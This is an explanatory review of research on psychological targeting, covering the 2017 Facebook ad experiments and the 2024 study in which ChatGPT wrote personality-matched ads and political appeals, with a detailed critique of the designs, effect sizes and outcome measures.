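# Matz et al. (2024): can AI-written messages matched to personality persuade at scale?

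## What is psychological targeting, and what did the 2017 Facebook experiments show?

In February 2024, Sandra Matz of Columbia Business School and five colleagues published "The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale" in *Scientific Reports*. They used GPT-3 and ChatGPT, two large language models (AI systems trained on text to write responses to prompts), to write ads and political appeals for people with a particular personality or moral outlook. They concluded that the messages had more influence when they matched the recipient, and that a model could do part of the work that had previously required a human writer.

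Psychological targeting means inferring people's psychological traits, often from their online behaviour, and sending them messages designed for those traits. It lets advertisers target character as well as age, sex and shopping history. It is a form of personalized persuasion, which requires identifying a recipient's profile and then writing a message that suits it. By the mid-2010s researchers had largely automated the first step. They could predict personality from Facebook profiles, tweets, blogs and Instagram pictures, without a questionnaire. But copywriters and designers still had to produce a new version of the message for every profile.

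The profile is usually based on the Big Five, the standard model of personality in psychology. Its traits are openness (a preference for novelty over convention), conscientiousness (orderliness and self-discipline), extraversion (enjoyment of company and excitement), agreeableness (warmth and cooperativeness) and neuroticism (proneness to worry and low mood). Each trait is a scale, and most people score near the middle.

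To show that psychological targeting works, researchers need to find a matching effect, which is extra response that comes from the fit between message and recipient, apart from the message's general quality. A witty ad may beat a dull one with everybody without any matching effect. Jacob Hirsh, Sonia Kang and Galen Bodenhausen looked for a matching effect in 2012. They wrote five versions of a mobile phone ad, one for each Big Five trait, and asked 324 people to rate them. People rated a version more highly when it suited their own personality. *Marketing Is More Effective When Targeted to Personality Profiles*, the Association for Psychological Science's summary for general readers, contrasts this approach with the usual practice of tailoring campaigns to demographic groups, within which personalities vary a great deal. However, the study measured survey answers, not purchases.

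### Three campaigns on Facebook

In *Psychological Targeting as an Effective Approach to Digital Mass Persuasion*, Matz, Kosinski and colleagues (2017) tested the idea on people during their ordinary use of Facebook. They ran three ad campaigns that reached about 3.7 million users and measured their behavior.

Facebook did not let advertisers select people by personality, so the researchers used Likes instead. A Like is a user's click of approval on a page about something such as a band or a hobby. Between 2007 and 2012, a Facebook app called myPersonality gave its users personality tests, and many of them also shared their Likes. For each Like, the researchers averaged the trait scores of the American users who had clicked it. To target extraversion, they kept Likes that had at least 400 followers and close to normal averages on the other four traits, then picked those with the highest and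 lowest average extraversion. "Making People Laugh" and "Slightly Stoopid" indicated extraverts, while "Stargate" and "Computers" indicated introverts. The researchers entered these Likes in the interest field of Facebook's ad platform, which then included anyone with at least one of them in the audience.

A single Like is weak evidence of someone's personality. The extraverted Likes had an average score 0.54 standard deviations above the mean, and the introverted ones only 0.20 below it, so the people targeted as introverts were only slightly more introverted than average. Matz and colleagues called their estimates conservative because a fuller profile should allow a better match. That is reasonable, but they also chose the most extreme Likes available, which makes the estimates less conservative.

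Two of the campaigns had a 2 × 2 design. The researchers made ads for people high on a trait and ads for people low on it, and aimed both kinds at both audiences, so half the combinations were matched and half were mismatched. An ad with broad appeal should do well in both audiences, and a keen audience should respond to both kinds of ad, so neither can by itself produce an advantage for matched ads.

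For a British online beauty retailer, professional designers made five ads for extraverts and five for introverts, and 38 women who judged them could easily tell the two sets apart. One extraverted ad showed women at a party under the line "Dance like no one's watching (but they totally are)", according to Entrepreneur's *Your Facebook Likes Can Tell Advertisers If You're an Introvert or Extrovert*; an introverted one showed a woman alone with the words "Beauty doesn't have to shout". Over seven days, the ads reached 3,129,993 women in the UK aged 18 to 40 and drew 10,346 clicks and 390 purchases.

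| Audience | Ad | People reached | Clicks | Purchases | Purchases per 100,000 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Introverted | Introverted (matched) | 762,197 | 2,637 | 121 | 15.9 |
| Introverted | Extraverted (mismatched) | 762,218 | 2,710 | 62 | 8.1 |
| Extraverted | Extraverted (matched) | 814,308 | 2,573 | 117 | 14.4 |
| Extraverted | Introverted (mismatched) | 791,270 | 2,426 | 90 | 11.4 |

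Both audiences bought more after the matched ad, by a factor of 1.95 among introverts and 1.26 among extraverts. The product of these factors is about 2.46, and its natural logarithm, 0.90, is the interaction coefficient Matz and colleagues reported (standard error 0.21, p < 0.001). Most of this interaction comes from the introverts. The difference among extraverts, 117 purchases against 90, could on its own be due to chance.

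Adding the rows together gives 238 purchases among the 1,576,505 people who saw matched ads and 152 among the 1,553,488 who saw mismatched ones. The odds ratio is 1.54 (confidence interval 1.25 to 1.90), which for events this rare means that purchases were about 1.54 times as frequent with matched ads. The paper's abstract describes this as "up to 50% more purchases". There were 15.1 purchases per 100,000 people with matched ads and 9.8 with mismatched ones, a difference of about 5 per 100,000, or about 84 extra sales over the whole matched half of the campaign. This would still matter to a shop, because each sale cost about £8 in advertising with matched ads, compared with £10.41 and £15.93 in the two mismatched groups.

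The click rate was 0.33% in both the matched and mismatched groups. Introverts in this campaign were no likelier to click on the introverted ads, although Entrepreneur told its readers that they were. If every purchase followed a click, 4.6% of those who clicked a matched ad went on to buy, against 3.0% of those who clicked a mismatched one. It is odd that the ads' effect would appear only after the click, when both groups had reached the same shop. Perhaps a matched ad put people in a better frame of mind to buy, or perhaps it attracted clicks from different people.

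The crossword app experiment matched ads to openness. The ads ran for twelve days in the United States and reached 84,176 people, producing 1,130 clicks and 500 installs. People who saw a matched ad had 1.38 times the odds of clicking (interval 1.22 to 1.56) and 1.31 times the odds of installing (1.09 to 1.58). Matching increased installs only in the low-openness audience, which the researchers reached through Likes such as "Farm Town" and "Uncle Kracker". In that audience, 0.96% installed the app after the matched ad and 0.41% after the mismatched one. In the high-openness audience the figures were 0.48% and 0.54%, a small, non-significant difference in favor of the mismatched ad, although high-openness people did click more on the matched ad.

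One of the experiments advertised a bubble-shooter game to its maker's existing audience, American women aged 35 and over who were connected to similar games. Their Likes suggested that they leaned introverted, so the researchers compared the company's standard text ("Ready? FIRE! Grab the latest puzzle shooter now!") with a quieter one ("Phew! Hard day? How about a puzzle to wind down with?"). The campaign reached 534,250 people and brought 1,837 installs. The number of clicks is 3,367 in the paper's table but 3,173 in its text. Compared with the standard text, the tailored text had an odds ratio of 1.30 for clicks and 1.15 for installs (1.05 to 1.27).

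This campaign had no mismatched ad and no extraverted audience, so the comparison cannot separate a matching effect from better copy. Tired people of any temperament might prefer the second text. Matz and colleagues pointed to supplementary evidence that general appeal was not the whole explanation, but that evidence does not establish how much of the 1.15 came from general appeal.

### Two objections

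In 2018 Byron Sharp, Nick Danenberg and Steven Bellman argued in a letter to *PNAS*, the journal that had published the experiments, that the data refute the claim for psychological targeting. A sceptic could point out that targeting had no evident effect on clicks in the largest campaign, or on installs among the high-openness audience. Matz and her co-authors replied that psychological targeting produces robust effects. The statistics support their side better. The interactions for purchases and installs are too strong to attribute to chance, and one audience without an effect narrows the claim but does not refute it.

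Dean Eckles, Brett Gordon and Garrett Johnson raised a more serious objection in their letter, also from 2018. They accepted the numbers but questioned what caused them. The researchers had defined the audiences, but Facebook's system, rather than random assignment, decided which members of each audience saw which ad. If the system showed the matched ads to people who were more likely to buy, those ads would sell more even if their wording had no effect. They calculated that confounding of 25% would be enough to explain the results for the beauty shop, 9% for the crossword app and 5% for the game.

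Those three numbers, 1.25, 1.09 and 1.05, are also the lower ends of the confidence intervals for purchases and installs. One way to read them is that if the people who saw the matched beauty ads were already 25% more likely to buy, for reasons unrelated to the ads, the data would no longer rule out that matching had no effect. For the game, it would be enough if they were already 5% more likely to install it.

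Matz and her co-authors replied that Facebook's optimization algorithms were highly unlikely to explain the effects. The original paper offers some support for this, since the interactions held up after controls for age and, in the crossword campaign, for gender as well. Eckles and his co-authors had declared ties to Facebook, which has an interest in what people believe about its ads. David Stillwell, who co-wrote the 2017 paper, had declared past revenue from myPersonality. The objection can be judged independently of these interests, because it concerns how an ad platform works, which other researchers could test.

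### What the platform does with an ad

*Where A-B Testing Goes Wrong* (Braun and Schwartz, 2024) describes a pattern called divergent delivery, in which a platform shows each ad to a different mix of users. (The name comes from Johnson, who co-wrote the letter.) The advertiser defines an audience, but the budget covers only part of it. The platform typically runs an auction for each chance to show an ad, and the winner depends on the bid and on the ad's "relevance" to that user, which is roughly the platform's prediction of how the user will respond. Two ads with different pictures and words have different relevance to the same person, so they reach different people even when the advertiser has given them the same audience.

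The testing tools that platforms offer do not solve this problem. In an A-B test, the standard way to compare two ads, the platform randomly assigns which ad each user is *eligible* to see, but then chooses non-randomly which eligible users to show it to. Adding a holdout group, which sees no ad, gives a fair estimate of one ad's effect on the people chosen to see it. The two ads still aren't comparable, because each estimate comes from a different mix of people.

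Braun and Schwartz illustrate the problem with an audience of "Poets" and "Quants" and two ads, one about words and one about numbers. The odds that a person who gets the words ad is a Poet, divided by the same odds for the numbers ad, equal 1 when both ads reach the same mix of people. If the ratio isn't 1, a comparison of sales combines the effect of the ads with differences between their audiences, and the error can be large enough to reverse the sign of the estimated effect.

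Differences in who sees each ad could easily produce a gap as big as the one in the beauty campaign, even if both ads were equally persuasive. In a hypothetical audience, keen shoppers buy at a rate of 30 per 100,000 and everyone else at 5, whichever ad they see. If keen shoppers are 40% of the people who see one ad and 12% of those who see the other, the purchase rates will be 15 and 8 per 100,000. The actual rates in the introverted audience were 15.9 and 8.1.

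Braun and Schwartz's evidence comes from a test they ran on Facebook in the summer of 2018, using recruitment ads for the City of Detroit. They tested 14 ads on users aged 18 to 40 within 20 miles of City Hall. The ads reached 96,150 people, 50.2% of them women. But women made up 52.2% of those who got the ads for domestic violence officers, which mostly pictured women, and 47.4% of those who got the ads with a male patrol officer in front. For two public-service ads used as controls, the shares of women were 57.0% and 50.8%. The researchers had not asked for these differences, and could see them only because Facebook breaks down results by gender.

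A gender skew of that size would not explain away either result by itself. If women responded at twice the rate of men, a shift from 47.4% to 52.2% women would raise the overall response by about 3%. That is close to the 5% needed to undo the bubble-shooter result but far below the 25% needed for the beauty shop. However, the algorithm relies mainly on private data about behaviour, and Braun and Schwartz warn that two groups can have similar demographics and still differ in the traits that drove the selection. This weakens the 2017 paper's controls for age and gender. Braun (2024), in *New paper on using A-B tests for academic research*, warns academics in particular that neither who enters such an experiment nor who sees which ad is random.

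The crossed design of the beauty and crossword campaigns gives some protection against bias from Facebook's choice of who saw each ad. If Facebook had found better customers for one of the two ads in general, that ad would have gained in both audiences, and the gain would have cancelled out of the interaction. To produce a false matching effect, the algorithm had to find better buyers for the introverted ads among the introverts and for the extraverted ads among the extraverts. This is possible because an ad's relevance depends on who sees it. The algorithm could also have made the matching effect look smaller. For example, it might have shown an extraverted ad to the most outgoing people in an audience of "Stargate" fans, which would have improved the mismatched ad's results. Nobody outside Facebook can tell which of these happened. Delivery may have been uneven in the crossword campaign,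 where the matched ad reached 18,210 people in the low-openness audience and the mismatched ad only 8,926, though a difference in budgets or prices could also explain that gap.

The three campaigns deserve different amounts of trust. The bubble-shooter result is very weak evidence about matching, because the campaign had no mismatched ad and a tiny skew in delivery would erase the result. The crossword result is suggestive for one of its two audiences. The beauty result is the best, because the gap in purchases is wide and appears in both audiences, but it rests on 390 sales, and it is puzzling that clicks didn't differ.

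The 2017 experiments still show that when an advertiser aimed matched ads through Facebook, more of the people reached went on to buy or install. The increase was large in relative terms but, for the beauty shop, amounted to a few extra sales per 100,000 people. It reflects the combined effect of the ad, the audience and Facebook's algorithm. That may be all an advertiser who plans to keep using Facebook needs to know, and Braun and Schwartz accept that divergent delivery matters only for some purposes. But the experiments are weak evidence for the psychological claim that people bought because the words fit their personality. A matching effect is a plausible explanation of the beauty campaign's results, and probably the most likely one given the earlier laboratory work, but the design cannot establish it. The 2024 studies avoided Facebook's algorithm by showing their messages to survey participants,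 but they did not observe any purchases.

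## How did the 2024 studies test AI-written messages, and what did each find?

In *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale*, Matz, Teeny and colleagues (2024) tested whether a large language model could write the personality-matched messages that still needed human writers. In *The Promise of Generative AI for Personalized Persuasion*, Teeny and Matz (2026) called the combined task of profiling people and writing for them the "identification-customization" challenge.

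The 2024 researchers had some reasons to expect AI-written messages to persuade. Language models learn from far more kinds of human expression than any copywriter could read. People also tend to write arguments that would persuade themselves, and the researchers thought a model would not share this bias. They also cited early claims that models could represent other people's mental states. The seven sub-studies test only whether the messages work, not whether these reasons are correct.

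### Short prompts and a quick check

The researchers gave the models little information. The entire prompt for one ad was "Write an iPhone ad for someone who is reserved and quiet", and GPT-3 responded with copy for a phone that "won't draw attention to itself". The ad for someone "extraverted and enthusiastic" ended with "let's party!" The adjectives came from a ten-item personality questionnaire. The researchers softened some of them, describing people low in agreeableness as "competitive" instead of "quarrelsome", but they kept "disorganized and careless" for low conscientiousness. They didn't request ads for neuroticism, because an ad that suits calm people should also appeal to anxious people.

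A version of GPT-3 called text-davinci-003 wrote the iPhone ads, and ChatGPT 3.5 Turbo wrote everything else. The quality was uneven. The iPhone ad for disorganized people actually promoted an app with reminders and to-do lists. All eight sneaker ads contain the words "look and feel their best", and the five climate speeches have the same structure, with the vocabulary changed to suit each moral outlook.

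To check the ads, Matz and colleagues asked 20 students to guess each ad's target from ten options. Random guessing would give about 2 correct answers per ad. At least 15 students identified the target of each iPhone ad. For the sneakers, all 20 identified both agreeableness ads, but only 8 identified the one for low conscientiousness.

Participants came from Prolific, an online platform that pays people to take part in research. The paper's total of 1,788 participants is the sum of the seven samples after the researchers removed people who failed attention checks. The researchers invited earlier participants back for Study 4, so the total includes at most about 1,490 different people.

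| Study | Sample | Messages | Task | Matching effect |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1a | 120 | iPhone ads for both ends of four traits | Choose between opposed ads on a scale | Openness, conscientiousness, extraversion |
| 1b | 471 | Same ads | Same, some told about the AI | Same three traits |
| 2 | 192 | Sneaker ads, exercise messages, climate speeches | Same scale; 100 points to divide among speeches | Openness, extraversion; loyalty, fairness, authority; none for exercise |
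| 3a | 192 | Four iPhone ads, one at a time | Rate each and name a price | Ratings: openness, extraversion. Price: extraversion |
| 3b | 196 | Five climate speeches, one at a time | Rate each and name a donation | Political ideology, on both measures |
| 3c | 320 | One iPhone ad and one speech per person | Rate each and name a sum | Ratings only |
| 4 | 297 | An ad written for the individual and a generic ad | Rate both and name a price | Personalized ad ahead for Rome, no significant gain for sneakers |

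### Choosing between opposed ads

In Study 1a, participants compared two iPhone ads written for opposite ends of a trait. They rated their preference between the ads on two 11-point scales and later completed a 30-item Big Five questionnaire. The researchers then tested whether a trait predicted which ad people preferred, holding constant the other traits, age, gender, education, employment and ethnicity. A better-written ad would shift everyone's preference alike, so a link between trait and preference is evidence of a matching effect.

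Matz and colleagues report these links as standardized coefficients (β), which give the change in preference, in standard deviations, associated with a one-standard-deviation increase in the trait. The coefficient was 0.40 for extraversion (about 1.2 points on the 11-point scale), 0.36 for openness and 0.29 for conscientiousness. For agreeableness it was −0.17, which is in the wrong direction but could be due to chance. The conscientiousness result depends on the statistical controls, since the correlation without them was only 0.16 and not significant.

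In Study 1b, 471 people saw the same ads. The coefficients fell to 0.29 for extraversion, 0.20 for conscientiousness and 0.16 for openness, and the coefficient for agreeableness was zero. Effects often shrink when researchers repeat a small study on a larger sample, and the larger sample makes the three positive results more credible. About two-thirds of the participants learned that an AI had written the ads, but this did not detectably change the effect of matching.

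Study 2 tested new products and new traits on 192 people. For Nike sneakers, openness and extraversion each had a coefficient of 0.19, while conscientiousness (0.08) and agreeableness (0.00) had no significant effect. The extraversion result is fragile because its simple correlation was 0.12 and not significant. Conscientiousness may have had no significant effect because most of the students hadn't been able to tell who the ad for careless people was for.

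The exercise messages matched people's regulatory focus, which is whether a person is driven more by gaining good outcomes (promotion) or avoiding bad ones (prevention). One message talked about setting goals and running a 5K, the other about preventing heart disease and diabetes. The study found no significant matching effect (coefficient 0.12, 95% confidence interval −0.03 to 0.27), but a sample of 192 could easily miss an effect this small. All 20 students had correctly identified both messages, so it is unlikely that ChatGPT had failed to express the difference. The paper's supplement prints the two messages under each other's prompts, but the students' answers suggest this is a mistake in the table.

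The climate speeches drew on moral foundations, five grounds on which people judge right and wrong: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. Liberals typically put more weight on care and fairness, and conservatives on the other three. Every speech argued for climate action. The fairness speech focused on poor communities that suffer the worst effects, and the loyalty speech on defending the people and places one loves. A moral foundation has no opposite that a contrasting speech could target, so the researchers asked participants to divide 100 points among the five speeches according to how persuasive they were. Because the total was fixed, strong supporters of climate action couldn't give every speech a higher score.

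People who valued fairness gave more points to the fairness speech (β = 0.25), and the same held for authority (0.22) and loyalty (0.17). There was no such effect for care or purity. Matching is different from general appeal. The purity speech received the most points on average (26), but people who cared about purity liked it no more than anyone else did. People who respected authority gave more points to the authority speech, even though it had the lowest average (13).

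The researchers also tested political ideology, which an advertiser can infer or buy more easily than a moral profile. More liberal participants gave more points to the care and fairness speeches combined (β = 0.22).

### One message at a time

People scrolling through a news feed do not usually see two opposed ads side by side. In Study 3a, participants therefore saw four iPhone ads one at a time, each written for the high end of a trait. They rated on seven-point scales how persuasive each ad was and how much it raised their interest. They also stated their hypothetical willingness to pay for the phone, between $1 and $1,000.

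Some people give high ratings to everything, and some have more to spend. To remove those differences, the researchers predicted each person's answer to one ad from their answers to the other three, and analysed what was left over. They looked only at openness and extraversion, the two traits for which matching had worked in both earlier studies. More extraverted people gave the extraverted ad higher ratings (β = 0.35), and more open people gave the openness ad higher ratings (β = 0.24). People one standard deviation higher in extraversion were willing to pay $33 more for the phone in the extraverted ad. The equivalent difference for openness was $19, which was not quite significant (p = 0.085). The $33 is an adjusted difference between more and less extraverted people, so it doesn't measure what an advertiser would gain by replacing a generic ad.

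Study 3b did much the same with the climate speeches, asking 196 people how much of $100 they would donate to the politician behind each one. The researchers subtracted the average for the purity, loyalty and authority speeches from the average for the care and fairness speeches. Each standard deviation of liberalism was associated with a $2 increase in this difference, and the ratings followed the same pattern. Almost all of the effect came from the fairness and loyalty speeches. The care speech should also have appealed more to liberals, but there was no sign of this in its ratings.

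Participants in Studies 3a and 3b still saw several versions of the same pitch and could notice how they differed. Study 3c removed that possibility by showing each of its 320 participants only one iPhone ad, written for either extraverts or introverts, and one climate speech, based on either fairness or loyalty. The researchers also preregistered the study, meaning they filed their plan before collecting the data. Their one notable change was to use the full ideology scale instead of dividing participants into two political groups, because the sample leaned so heavily liberal. The plan had listed this analysis as an extra check.

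The ratings again showed a matching effect, with coefficients of 0.25 for the phone and 0.23 for the speeches. The coefficients for willingness to pay were only 0.04 and 0.08, and neither was close to significant. Extraverts would spend somewhat more on the phone whichever ad they saw, and liberals would donate more to either politician. The confidence intervals are too wide to rule out a modest effect of matching on spending, but this study had the cleanest design of the three and did not reproduce the effects on willingness to pay from 3a and 3b.

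### An ad written for one person

Studies 1 to 3 used a small set of messages and measured people's traits afterwards. Study 4 started with each person's profile and then generated the ad, as a real campaign would. Six to nine months after Study 3, the researchers invited back earlier participants, whose questionnaire scores they already had. Of the 303 who responded, 297 passed the attention checks. They retook the personality test at the end, and their new scores correlated with the old ones at 0.88 on average, so the profiles were not badly out of date.

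For each person, the researchers converted openness, conscientiousness and extraversion scores into percentiles and picked the trait farthest from the 50th. They left out agreeableness because the earlier studies had found no matching effect for it. In the paper's example, someone at the 40th percentile for openness, the 70th for extraversion and the 15th for conscientiousness is labelled "low conscientiousness", because the 15th is the farthest from the 50th. A score of 33 or below counted as low and 66 or above as high, and all but ten people were labelled low or high on a trait. The most common label was high extraversion, with 72 people.

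ChatGPT then wrote two ads for each participant, one for a weekend in Rome and one for Nike sneakers. The Rome prompt named the trait, as in "scores low on the Big Five personality trait of Conscientiousness", while the sneaker prompt used adjectives, such as "disorganized and careless". Both prompts included an instruction not to mention the traits, though one of the Rome ads for extraverts ends with a promise of "the extraverted side of life". The example for low conscientiousness is more subtle, with a suggestion to sleep in and the question "who cares about schedules and plans?"

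For comparison, the researchers had ChatGPT write five generic ads per product from prompts that didn't describe a reader, and randomly assigned each participant one of them. The generic Rome ad in the paper mentions the Colosseum and local trattorias, and includes three hashtags.

Everyone rated a personalized and a generic ad for each product, in random order, on the same seven-point scales as before. They also moved a slider to show how much they would pay, up to $2,000 for the trip and $150 for the sneakers. The between-subjects analysis used only the first ad each person saw for a product, so it compared different people. The within-subjects analysis compared each person's answers to the two ads.

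| Gain from the personalized ad | Between subjects | Within subjects |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rome, rating out of 7 | 0.43 | 0.24 |
| Rome, willingness to pay | $117 | $58 |
| Sneakers, rating out of 7 | 0.17 (not significant) | 0.11 (not significant) |
| Sneakers, willingness to pay | $5.28 (not significant) | $1.85 (not significant) |

The $117 is the most striking number in the paper, but it is very uncertain. Its confidence interval, converted into dollars, runs from roughly $5 to $230. The within-subjects figure is less uncertain. Participants were willing to pay $916 on average after the personalized ad and about $858 after the generic one, a rise of 7%. This increase may be smaller than the $117 because people who have just named a price tend to stay near it when asked again.

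The generic ads in Study 4 address a gap in Studies 1 to 3. When a matched ad beats a mismatched one, the matched ad may have attracted people or the mismatched one may have put them off, and Matz and colleagues acknowledge that the earlier studies can't distinguish the two. But Study 4 has no mismatched ads, a weakness it shares with the 2017 bubble-shooter campaign. A prompt that describes a reader may lead ChatGPT to write livelier copy, which would beat the generic ad with any reader. The three personalized Rome ads printed in the paper are all longer than the generic one. Showing some participants an ad written for somebody else would have tested whether the match itself mattered.

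### Why the results were uneven

Matching worked best for openness and extraversion. Matz et al. suggest that this is because these are the most visible of the Big Five traits, so a model's training data may contain more about them. Algorithms also predict these two traits from Facebook posts better than they predict conscientiousness or agreeableness. Visibility doesn't explain very well why matching failed for agreeableness, because the students easily recognized the agreeableness ads. ChatGPT could evidently write for the trait, but agreeable people didn't prefer the result.

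Matz et al. (2024) offer two other explanations for the agreeableness result. Agreeable people may be easier to persuade whatever the message. That might weaken the preference for a matched ad, but less agreeable people should still have leaned towards the "competitive" version. The ads may also have missed what agreeable people value, namely altruism and social harmony. This explanation seems more promising, although the sneaker ad did praise the reader's "caring and empathetic nature", which perhaps gave people little reason to buy shoes.

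The 2024 studies left open whether human-written ads would show the same differences between traits. *LLM-Generated Ads* (Meguellati, Civelli and colleagues, 2025) gives a partial answer, having tested openness and neuroticism with 400 people. Matching an ad to openness helped whether a model or a human expert had written it, while matching to neuroticism helped in neither case. This suggests that some of the unevenness comes from the traits themselves, though the study did not test agreeableness. In direct comparisons, people chose the AI-written ads 51.1% of the time, about as often as the experts' ads.

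Matz et al. (2024) give two explanations for the gap between the Rome and sneaker results. A trip offers many activities to choose from, so an ad can change what it promises as well as its tone, and people care more about a good fit when a purchase is expensive. Both explanations are reasonable, but the tests also differed in other ways. The Rome prompts named the trait while the sneaker prompts described it, and every participant saw the Rome ads first. We can't tell from the study which of these differences mattered.

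Matching also affected ratings more than willingness to pay. The authors consider this normal because what people would spend depends heavily on their income and on how much they already want the product. They think it might take larger samples or repeated exposure to detect an effect on spending. But the same pattern would appear if matching only improved people's opinion of the ad.

### One trait at a time

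The researchers originally planned to give ChatGPT each person's full profile in Study 4. In trials, the model wrote a separate sentence for each trait, such as openness, extraversion, and conscientiousness, instead of one combined appeal to somebody who is, for instance, both curious and shy. They therefore used one trait per person. That was a limitation of a 2023 model with simple prompts, and newer models may not share it. But as of May 2026, most research on personalized persuasion still targeted a single trait, according to Kellogg Insight's *Is AI Mastering the Art of Persuasion?* (2026).

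Matz and colleagues consider their estimates conservative. Their prompts were one sentence long and described only broad traits, the messages had no pictures, and better models were already appearing while they worked. Richer prompts and newer models could well produce stronger messages. But other features of the studies push the estimates up. The researchers measured personality with questionnaires, which are more accurate than guesses from someone's Likes. They carried forward the traits and speeches that had done best in earlier rounds, and in Study 4 they targeted each person's most extreme trait. They also paid participants to read the ads, whereas most people who see an ad online can scroll past it.

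## How large are the effects, and do they amount to persuasion?

The typical matching effect in the 2024 studies is small. In Study 1b, the largest test of the iPhone ads, the coefficient for extraversion was 0.29. Preferences on the 11-point scale had a standard deviation of 3.0, so between two people of the same age, education and other traits, one who was a standard deviation more extraverted leaned about 0.9 points further towards the "let's party!" ad. That is a large difference in extraversion, since only about one person in six is that far above the average.

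Extraversion explains little of the variation in people's preferences between the two ads. Its simple correlation with those preferences was 0.18, which accounts for about 3% of the variation. Assuming normal distributions, the more extraverted of two randomly chosen participants would lean more towards the extraverted ad about 56% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

Study 4 gives nearly the same figure by a different calculation. On average, people rated the personalized Rome ad 0.24 points above the generic one. Dividing that by the standard deviation of the differences between each person's two ratings gives d = 0.16. If the differences follow a normal distribution, about 56% of people would rate the personalized ad higher and 44% the generic one. The split would be 58 to 42 for willingness to pay for the trip (d = 0.19) and 53 to 47 for the sneaker ratings (d = 0.08). Some people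 probably gave both ads the same score, which would lower both shares.

Effects of this size are normal in persuasion research. O'Keefe and Hoeken (2021), in *Message Design Choices Don't Make Much Difference to Persuasiveness*, reviewed 1,149 studies and found that choosing one way of writing a message over another typically made a difference of about r = 0.10. On that scale, the effects on the Rome ratings were about 0.15 when comparing different people and 0.09 when comparing each person's own ratings. A 2022 meta-analysis by Joyal-Desmarais and colleagues found an average effect of r = 0.17 for tailored messages (cited in Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky, 2024, *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting*). The result is believable because ChatGPT's messages, written from a one-sentence prompt, had roughly the usual effect of tailoring, or slightly less.

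Matz and colleagues argue that small effects add up, because people see hundreds of ads a day and AI can personalize them at almost no cost. The point about cost is good, but none of the seven sub-studies measured what happens when people see many matched ads. Rival advertisers with the same tools would also presumably cancel out some of each other's gains.

### The tally of 33 effects

Matz and colleagues summarize their results by reporting that 30 of 33 effects were in the expected direction and 20 were statistically significant. If matching never worked, fewer than two of the 33 would be expected to reach significance by chance.

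Matz et al. (2024) also report that the share of significant effects is higher than chance, with t = 8.30. The coefficients printed in the paper reproduce that number, but in a test of whether their average, 0.18, differs from zero, not whether the share of significant effects is higher than chance. (This requires reading the coefficient for the care speech, printed as −0.06, as positive, which its confidence interval implies.) The test also assumes that the 33 effects are independent, which they aren't. Eleven come from the same 192 people in Study 2, and some of those overlap because the ideology result reuses the points people gave to the care and fairness speeches. Study 3 reused ads and speeches from the first two studies, and everybody in Study 4 had taken part before.

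A rough correction for the overlap is to average the effects within each sub-study and test the seven averages. They range from 0.13 to 0.25, and their mean is still clearly above zero (p ≈ 0.00002, compared with about 0.000000002 for the original test). So the overlap makes the evidence look stronger than it is, but doesn't change the basic answer. The correction doesn't address the reuse of messages, which is a bigger problem. If GPT-3 happened to write an unusually good pair of ads for extraverts and introverts, that luck would show up in several of the 33 effects. The tally is good evidence that these messages had matching effects, but weaker evidence about what a model would produce for another product.

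### Better than what?

In the abstract, Matz and colleagues write that personalized messages had "significantly more influence than non-personalized messages". Only Study 4 included non-personalized messages, and the personalized ad did significantly better there for Rome but not for sneakers. The researchers never compared personalized political messages with non-personalized ones, although the abstract lists political appeals among the domains where the claim held.

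There are two decent replies. First, the sneaker results pointed the same way, and the gap between the two products is small enough to be chance, so "one out of two" may be too harsh a score. Second, any single message sent to everybody will suit some readers and put off others, so beating a mismatched message has some practical value, even if it isn't the same as beating a generic one.

The second reply assumes that the alternatives are about equally good, but in Study 2 the purity speech averaged twice as many points as the authority speech, which got 13. On a scale from 0 to 100 with a mean of 13, a standard deviation can't exceed about 34 points. The matching effect for authority was 0.22, so people one standard deviation higher in respect for authority gave that speech at most about 7 points more, and probably much less. Unless people who respect authority had an unusual dislike of the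 purity speech, most of them probably still preferred it. A campaign that sent everyone the purity speech might well have done better than one that matched. A campaign manager needs to know which would do better, and can't tell from the matching effect alone.

### Liking an argument and changing one's mind

Someone who gave 40 points to the fairness speech might have already supported climate action, or might have opposed it and found this the least bad of five arguments for it. The researchers did not measure support for climate action before and after the speeches, or compare readers with people who had read nothing. In Study 3, half of each rating of an iPhone ad was how strongly the person agreed that it "has made me more interested in the iPhone". This measures change, but it relies on people to notice and report the change in themselves.

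The best defence of using such ratings is that they correlate with real persuasion. Dillard, Weber and Vail (2007), in *The relationship between the perceived and actual effectiveness of persuasive messages*, pooled 40 results and found a correlation of 0.41 between perceived persuasiveness and attitudes, after an upward correction for measurement error. Simchon and colleagues cite this figure to justify using ratings in research on political targeting, where there may be no click or purchase to count.

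In *Message Pretesting Using Perceived Persuasiveness Measures* (2019), the communication researcher Daniel O'Keefe argues that this correlation doesn't show which message will persuade more. It is a correlation across people, meaning that people who call a message persuasive tend to agree with it afterwards. That could happen even if the message had no effect. A smoker who is about to quit will probably think well of an anti-smoking ad and then quit, while a committed smoker will think it stupid and carry on. To choose between messages, one needs to know whether the message with the higher average rating also has the larger average effect.

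These two correlations can have opposite signs. O'Keefe constructs an example with three messages and twelve people in which ratings and effects correlate at 0.96 across people, yet the message with the best average rating has the smallest average effect. Real data are less extreme but not encouraging. In an earlier review of 151 pairs of messages, O'Keefe found that the higher-rated message was the more effective one 58% of the time, not significantly better than chance. Across 35 studies, the average correlation at the level of messages was −0.05.

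This objection is especially damaging for studies of matching. People who already want an iPhone will rate every iPhone ad highly, and that goodwill probably produces much of the 0.41. Matz and colleagues were right to remove it to find a matching effect, but that leaves only a difference between messages, which the 0.41 doesn't measure.

O'Keefe's numbers may be too pessimistic. If most pairs of messages differ only slightly in real persuasiveness, an experiment will often get their true order wrong through sampling error, and even a perfect rating would then score well below 100%. Some direct evidence also points the other way. *Examining the longitudinal relationship between perceived and actual message effectiveness* (Ma, Gottfredson and colleagues, 2024) reports a randomized trial of vaping prevention ads, in which the ads people perceived as more effective at the start led to lower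 susceptibility to vaping much later. This is more relevant than the 0.41, but it's one trial about one health topic. *Does perceived message effectiveness cause persuasion or vice versa?* presents statistical models in which perceived effectiveness precedes persuasion. Those results don't answer O'Keefe, because they concern the order of cause and effect within people, and his point holds whichever comes first.

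A better measure would have been to ask people about their own views or plans after showing them a randomly chosen message. *Persuasive Message Pretesting Using Non-Behavioral Outcomes* compares results from 317 studies and finds that one message's advantage over another is very similar whether researchers measure attitudes, intentions or behavior. People's answers are therefore a reasonable substitute for watching what they do. The closest measure in the 2024 studies is willingness to pay.

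### Hypothetical money

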